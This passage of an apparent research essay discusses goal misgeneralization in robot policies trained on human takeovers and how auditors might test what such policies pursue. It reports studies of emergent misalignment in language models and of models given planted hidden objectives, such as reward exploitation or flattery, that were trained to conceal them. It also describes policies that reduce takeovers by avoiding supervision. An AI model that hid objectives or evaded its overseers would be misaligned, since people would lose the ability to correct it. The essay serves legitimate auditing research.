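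The problem is still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, policies that repeat their own last action, and robots that tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another case. The general remedy is to ask the expert during operation, which is expensive.

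Causal confusion makes mimicry a less accurate description of what a policy has learned. The car that brakes only when its brake light is already on matches the driver on 98 percent of recorded steps, but it doesn't brake as she would when a pedestrian steps out, because it learned to react to the light instead of the pedestrian. Nobody would conclude from this that it wants to hit pedestrians, so a failure to copy the supervisor is not, by itself, evidence of a different goal.

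### Following a bad guide

In other failures, the behaviour stays competent and looks purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that keep their abilities in a new situation but use them for something their designers did not intend. In one case, an agent in a simulated landscape had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following, although it could observe its penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

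*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, reports that the agent even repeats a wrong route after its guide has gone. It had trained only with near-perfect guides, so it had never needed to judge whether a guide was worth following.

This agent learned to follow its partner from a reward for visiting the right spheres, not from training by imitation. The case therefore does not show that cloned policies follow bad guides, and a policy trained on takeovers usually has no guide to follow once it works alone. The case does challenge the phrase "no further goal". Shah and colleagues treat imitating the partner as the agent's goal, in the sense that its behaviour in the new setting is a good way of doing that. On this definition, which doesn't require the agent to represent or desire the goal, mimicry can itself be a goal.

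Another of their examples is closer to learning from takeovers, because the system learned the task only from demonstrations. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates a sum such as "j + o − 6". Each sum had two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right questions. When a sum had none, as in "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

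Every dialogue shared a feature that the researchers did not mean to teach. Corrections also share an unintended feature, since each begins with the machine in trouble. A policy trained only on corrections would have no examples of the human driving when nothing was wrong, so it might try to recover from trouble that isn't there. Adding ordinary demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does at the start, should make this less likely.

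### Broad effects of narrow demonstrations

In language models, copying a narrow set of examples can change behaviour well outside their subject. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with thousands of examples of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects did not change in this way.

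The training method is close to cloning, since it makes the recorded answers more probable. Yet training on bad car advice changes the model broadly, which suggests that a model can also learn something about the kind of person who would give such advice. On the mimicry account, one might expect it to give bad car advice and otherwise stay the same. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, develop this idea about character in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text and that later training makes some of them more likely. This would explain why training on insecure code has no such effect when the user asks for the code, because writing it is then a sign of following instructions rather than malice.

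Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside the model, where they identified a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models better behaved. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in a smaller model before any harmful training. Blocking it during training on bad advice reduced malicious answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Although harmful intent affected the first training step, the model trained on insecure code gave no more malicious answers than one trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

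The explanation remains open. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for looking first at how similar the training examples and test questions appear to the model, before turning to explanations based on characters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. They consider the cause unresolved, partly because earlier studies used different models, data and measurements.

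These results show that a policy can learn more from demonstrations than their subject matter. They are much weaker evidence about a driving network that starts untrained. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the relevant patterns to web pages with stories about villains and domination. A network that has only received speeds and distances has no such stories to draw on. If HACO's cars were too cautious on the open road, ordinary overgeneralisation from the rescues would be enough to explain it.

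The question is more open for robots built on pretrained language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how it would behave afterward, so what a robot's network contained before the first takeover may matter a great deal. Training on a run of takeovers with sudden braking might make the robot act like a nervous person in other tasks too. But cloning may weaken what the network learned from text, since *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) reports that training on robot demonstrations gradually overwrites it.

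The data also differ, because the bad advice was synthetic and consistently wrong, while most corrections are honest attempts to help. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misbehaviour only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. About 200 harmless examples were also enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code. Ordinary takeovers are therefore unlikely to produce a malicious robot, though a milder change of manner remains possible.

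### Rules that do more than copy

The mimicry account is most convincing when the training rule only trains the policy to copy the supervisor. One way to test whether the account fits another rule is to ask whether more training would change a policy that already acts exactly as the supervisor would.

| Rule | Would training change a perfect copy of the supervisor? |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | No, if the policy's inputs show what she reacts to |
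| Predictive Preference Learning | Yes, if she sometimes chooses the overridden action herself, because the comparisons keep making it less likely |
| PVP | Yes, after the short takeover in the corridor, where going left from cell 2 scores more than going right |
| HACO | Yes, because it also rewards varied actions |
| RLIF | Not because of the penalty, if she never objects to her own way of acting |

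PVP's pacing robot is the clearest counterexample to mimicry, because the supervisor would never have paced and no takeover demonstrated pacing. Li and colleagues also present HACO as a method that accounts for where an action leads instead of "only mimicking the expert's behaviors at each step". When a training rule combines proxy values with a cloning loss, as in Peng and colleagues' mobile robots, the policy is only partly a copy of the supervisor, and the extent of the copying may vary from state to state.

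RLIF doesn't fit the mimicry account, though the mismatch is less obvious. A perfect copy of the supervisor would avoid the penalty, so mimicry is one good solution. In Luo and colleagues' walking test, a walker that merely copied the weak expert would have given the simulated supervisor little reason to step in, but training produced a much better way to walk.

A defender could widen the account so that the policy does whatever the supervisor would accept, whether or not she would do it herself. The account then covers the walker but loses most of its predictive power. For example, the corridor supervisor who steps in only at the stairs would accept a robot that docks, one that paces and one that never moves.

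## Auditing how the policy generalises

As long as the corridor stays the same, all three accounts fit a robot that always goes right. An auditor has to predict what the policy will do in situations where nobody has watched it, and each account gives her a way to test her prediction.

An auditor who takes the intentional stance lists the goals the policy might have and looks for situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour. She can only find a goal that is on her list, so she should ask what else was true whenever the robot did well. In the corridor, the dock was also the cell furthest from the stairs and the last cell on the right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy goal" for a goal that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended one during training but not in new environments.

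An auditor who uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) changes the layout and the effects of the robot's actions until few reward functions still fit its behaviour. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show that y matters. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the experimenter also learns something about how much the agent values each square.

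An experimenter who fully controls what each action does can measure every state's value. She offers the agent choices between pairs of states until she knows its favourite and least favourite. For each remaining state, she lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. If the agent starts to prefer the gamble when the chance of reaching the favourite passes 60 percent, the state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without such experiments, the errors can be large. In simulated mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

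On the mimicry account, the auditor looks for places where the supervisor was never recorded. She asks the supervisor to drive there, keeps those drives out of the training data, and compares them with what the policy does. After the short takeover in the corridor, the record contains the supervisor's action only in cell 1, so the comparison should start with cells 2 and 3.

### Three changes to the corridor

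Suppose a robot always goes right in the original corridor, and its camera shows the stairs, the dock and the supervisor. The auditor starts it in cell 2 in three new settings. In the first two, the supervisor still watches and takes over only when the robot is about to go onto the stairs. The auditor records the moves the policy proposes, so the supervisor can stop a dangerous move without spoiling the test. A dash means the hypothesis makes no prediction.

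| Hypothesis | Dock at the left end, no stairs | Stairs at the right end, no dock | Original layout, no supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants the dock | left, into the dock | — | right, into the dock |
| wants distance from the stairs | — | left, to the far end | right, into the dock |
| repeats the movement | right, to the far end | right, onto the stairs | right, into the dock |
| avoids takeovers | — | anything except right from cell 3 | — |

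Removing the supervisor is the test most like ordinary use, but it may reveal very little. If the robot goes right, it does what three of the hypotheses predict, but its behaviour is also compatible with avoiding takeovers, because there are none to avoid. If it heads for the stairs as soon as she is gone, those three hypotheses are wrong.

Moving the dock to the left end tests whether the robot merely repeats its old movement, but it can't show whether the robot wants to get away from the stairs, because they are no longer there. The auditor therefore needs both changed layouts. A robot that goes left to the dock in one and right onto the stairs in the other would be especially worrying. It seems to follow the dock when it sees one and repeat its old movement when it doesn't, so an auditor who had only moved the dock would have thought it safe.

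Another layout separates three of the hypotheses in a single run. With stairs at both ends and the dock in cell 1, the robot goes left if it has learned to reach the dock, stays put if it has learned to keep its distance from the nearest stairs, and goes right if it has learned to repeat its movement. But this corridor looks less like the original, so an odd move may only mean that the network misread the camera image. Such failures are easier to recognise when only one thing changes at a time.

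The auditor also has to check what the robot can observe. If it senses only its cell number, it must make the same moves in all three settings, whatever it wants.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a similar test on an agent that learned from rewards. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a grid and the lava never moved. The policy was a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions, and the tree suggested that the agent would fail in other layouts. The agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava. Most policies trained on takeovers are neural networks, which nobody can read in this way.

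### Sharing a goal or simulating the supervisor

A robot that finds the dock in new places might share its supervisor's goal or simulate her choices. An auditor can tell which by watching the robot in situations where the supervisor regularly makes a mistake.

Suppose the supervisor wants the robot docked as soon as possible, but she chooses between docks by how close they look on her screen and forgets about walls. In this constructed example, the auditor sets up a junction with three exits:

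- The left exit leads to a dock 3 metres away, but behind a wall, so the route is 9 metres long.
- The exit straight ahead leads to a dock 5 metres away with nothing in between.
- The right exit, which the robot used most often in training, leads to no dock.

A robot that shares her goal goes straight ahead, one that simulates her goes left, and one that repeats the movement goes right.

Suppose that she is misled by the wall at 8 out of 10 such junctions, and that a robot sharing her goal would choose the wrong dock 1 time in 10. The auditor can estimate that error rate from junctions without a misleading wall. If the robot then takes the long route at 4 of 5 junctions, this result is about 900 times as likely if it simulates her (probability 0.41) as if it shares her goal (0.00045).

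Before accepting this, the auditor should check that the robot can find its way round a wall when there is only one dock. If it can't, it may be going left just because it plans poorly. The supervisor's mistake should also be in her judgement rather than her steering, since a robot could share her goal and still have learned to steer jerkily from her.

If the robot goes straight ahead, it isn't copying the supervisor's choices, but it may not share her goal either. A robot trained with PVP might prefer the short route because it leads sooner to a move she has demonstrated. In *Q-OIL*, the finished policies often preferred better actions than the ones people had used to correct them, but those robots also had a task reward. Nobody appears to have tried the test on a policy trained without a task reward.

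### Why fewer takeovers may mean little

Engineers often treat a falling takeover rate as a sign that the policy is improving. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, the share of steps under human control fell during training, and separate drives without a supervisor confirmed that the car had learned to drive. Without such drives, the rate is hard to interpret. If we ignore unnecessary takeovers, it is the product of two things:

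takeover rate = rate of mistakes × share of mistakes that the supervisor catches

Suppose the robot makes a mistake in 10 percent of runs and the supervisor catches 90 percent of those mistakes, so she takes over in 9 percent of runs. A month later, she takes over in 3 percent. The robot may now make mistakes in only 3.3 percent of runs, or it may still make them in 10 percent while she catches only 30 percent of them.

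A tired supervisor can start to miss mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that constant demands on a person lead to wrong or delayed feedback, and they kept their sessions to about an hour, with at least three hours' rest afterwards. A supervisor may also come to trust the robot and watch it less closely.

The auditor can measure the supervisor's attention by planting mistakes. If the supervisor catches 6 of 20 planted mistakes, the best estimate is that she catches 30 percent and that the robot hasn't improved. Twenty is a small sample, so the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent, but it is very unlikely that she still catches 90 percent.

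The policy may also avoid takeovers by doing nothing. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with a task reward and a penalty for situations in which the program expected a takeover. Their main measure of human effort was the share of steps under human control over the last five attempts. The operator was to take over only if the hand was about to leave its workspace or drop the object, so a hand that never moved would have had no steps under human control.

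With the penalty, human control fell to 1.8 percent of steps by the end of training on a drawer-opening task, compared with 11.3 percent for a similar method without it. Yin and colleagues then disabled the takeover pedal and counted running out of time as a failure. The hand opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method, so the policy wasn't avoiding takeovers by not attempting the task. The task reward probably helped. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lunar lander only to avoid takeovers, with no task reward, and it learned to stay away from the ground.

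### What a clean record establishes

Suppose the auditor runs the policy 300 times without a supervisor and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A policy that fails 1 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance of completing 300 independent test runs without a failure, and a worse policy has a smaller chance. If all 300 runs are clean, the auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For n clean runs, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

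The robot hand in Yin and colleagues' study picked up a cube in 30 of 30 attempts, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent.

The runs must also be independent. If a corridor robot always makes the same move in the same cell, the auditor learns no more from 300 runs of the same test than from one. If she runs ten layouts 30 times each, and the layout largely determines whether the robot fails, she has closer to ten independent observations than 300. Seeing no failures in any of the ten layouts would only bound the failure rate at about 26 percent.

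The bound also applies only to situations like those she sampled. Suppose all 300 test corridors have the dock on the right, but 5 percent of the corridors where the robot will work have it on the left. The robot could fail in every one of those, and its overall failure rate could be nearly 6 percent. More runs with the dock on the right would barely lower that figure, because 5 percentage points of it come from corridors of a kind the auditor never tested.

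An auditor can look for the worst layouts instead of sampling typical ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies this idea to training. A policy's regret in an environment is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would. Training for a high average reward on randomly varied grids produced policies that followed proxy goals. Methods that look for layouts with high regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. A takeover record contains no rewards, so the auditor can't calculate regret from it. But the auditor could ask the supervisor to compare the robot's route with her own, and look for layouts where she finds the robot's much worse.

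### What current studies test

Besides testing HACO in 50 unseen scenes, Li and colleagues ran a harder transfer test in another simulator, CARLA. They trained a car in one simulated town and tested it in a second:

| Method | Training steps | Success in the new town | Safety violations | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, with a human supervisor | 8,000 | 0.35 | 11.84 | 1,579 |
| PPO, reinforcement learning with a reward | 500,000 | 0.35 | 80.84 | 1,591 |

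After about ten minutes of training, HACO matched the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning with far fewer safety violations, but it failed in nearly two thirds of its drives. The comparison includes no success rate for the first town, so it isn't clear how many of these failures came from the move to another town. An auditor would most want to know whether the failed cars were driving badly or driving competently towards the wrong goal, and the comparison doesn't show this either.

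Yin and colleagues kept their tests closer to the training conditions. They varied the hand's approach and the positions of the object and drawer handle, but only within the workspace used for the demonstrations. They trained each method once per task, with one operator. Such tests show whether a skill still works after small changes, but they don't distinguish between goals that could explain the same behaviour.

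Testing a car on new maps doesn't necessarily show whether it wants to reach its destination or only follows its navigation signal. In the 50 unseen scenes, HACO's cars received navigation information that guided them to the destination, so both kinds of car would behave the same. To tell them apart, an auditor would need a car that can also find its destination another way, such as by reading road signs, and would then have to make the two sources conflict.

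The takeover studies described so far also don't compare the policy's choices in the new setting with those the supervisor makes when she drives there herself. Li and colleagues measured how well a person drove in their main simulator, but two drivers can reach the same destination by different routes and for different reasons.

Research on agents trained with rewards offers a better model. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained some of them again with a different object. They tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

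To check whether these choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modelled the probability that an agent prefers A to B as

σ(score of A − score of B)

σ is the same function as in Predictive Preference Learning. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time and A over C 88 percent. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agents chose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct about 90 percent of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen.

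Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Their preference for features of the first object also persisted after training on the second, which matters for takeovers because many robots are first trained on demonstrations. An auditor could run the same kind of test on a household robot by offering it pairs of objects that resemble its dock in different ways. The test should include objects from the robot's earlier training.

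A policy may also follow different goals in different situations. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the researchers could predict from a few features of the maze when it would ignore the cheese. They also found activity inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could use this activity to redirect the network.

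### Reading beliefs inside a network

Inspecting a policy's internals can help when its behaviour is ambiguous. A robot that misses the dock may not be looking for it, or it may be looking in the wrong place. If the auditor could read the robot's internal estimate of where the dock is, she could tell which.

Researchers usually use a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as the position of a wall, from a network's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests. They described grids in text to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs per grid.

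The model chose a best possible move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against a habit such as always drifting to the right. But a key that served no purpose also influenced the model's moves. When the researchers left a key in the grid with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key.

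Their probe predicted what was in each cell with about 70 percent accuracy. Its map was blurred, but even on the largest grids its best guess for the goal was less than two steps away on average. Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on this decoded map:

- On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were the best ones on the decoded map.
- Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map.

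More than half of the mistakes could be sensible moves based on a wrong belief. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because with only four possible moves, a mistaken move will sometimes be correct on an unrelated map by chance. In most conditions, the real grid also explained the model's moves better than the decoded grid did.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes decoded the map had no effect. The evidence that the decoded map guides the model's moves is therefore weak.

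### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers have found stronger causal evidence in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned from rewards and had no built-in model of the game. They investigated it in three steps:

1. They trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it.
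2. They watched these predictions develop as the agent computed. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When they made it wait before moving, the predictions improved.
3. They changed the plan. In puzzles with a short and a long route, they added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one.

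The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most 34 percent of the time on average. An auditor who found this kind of plan in a household robot would have good evidence that the robot was working toward an outcome and not just reacting.

Such a plan may not work on larger problems. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that failed on a 40-by-40 board because its plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. A robot that plans well in a test room might fail in a warehouse for the same reason, even though its goal is unchanged.

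A network may also find a good plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the chess network Leela favoured at each stage of its computation. In 8,648 puzzles, Leela found the winning move partway through and then chose another. Its look-ahead was working, but later layers shifted its choice towards safer play. When the researchers weakened this effect, Leela solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

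Leela's training relies more on imitation than the Sokoban agent's does. The part of its network that chooses moves learns to predict which moves a search program will examine most, so it can learn to look ahead by imitation and still override that look-ahead with a habit. A driving policy that learned caution from its supervisor's takeovers might do something similar, so finding a route to the destination represented in its network would not prove that the car will take that route.

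### Audits with a planted objective

This evidence would be easier to judge if someone knew the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what had been planted. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

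The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools for inspecting the network's internals raised success from 40 to 47 percent on some of the models trained on documents, but on comparable models trained on examples, success stayed at about 34 percent. This last result is discouraging for audits of takeover-trained policies, which also learn from examples.

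Investigators sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the answer. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing programs that passed only particular tests. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A person auditing a robot could make the same mistake if the robot's real goal wasn't on her list of possible goals.

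Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a behaviour planted through narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Their main results also come from a single base model. Auditors can question a language model, but they can only test a corridor robot by putting it in different situations.

Nobody trained any of these language models, game-playing networks or maze agents on takeovers. A study that did so could follow the same plan with a known aim. Suppose that a household robot learns in rooms where the dock is nearly always under a window. The organisers would need to:

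1. **Give the supervisors different aims.** Some steer the robot to the dock and others to the window. A third group steers to the dock but makes a habitual mistake, and a fourth only stops collisions. In a few training rooms, the dock and the window are in different places, so that the robot has a chance to learn the difference.
2. **Use several training rules.** HG-DAgger, PVP and RLIF may turn the same takeovers into different behaviour.
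3. **Check that the aim took hold.** The supervisor's aim is not necessarily the robot's, as the pacing robot showed. The organisers therefore test each robot in rooms that the auditors never see, and record what it learned to do.
4. **Vary what the auditors get.** Some can only watch the robot. Others also receive the takeover record or access to the network.
5. **Ask for predictions as well as a name.** The auditors say what the robot is after and where it will go in a new set of rooms.

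With twelve robots and four possible answers for each, an auditor who guessed would get about three right on average, and would get seven or more right only 1.4 percent of the time. The predictions are the harder part of the test, because an auditor might correctly identify the window as a robot's goal and still not know what the robot will do in a room with two windows, or with none.
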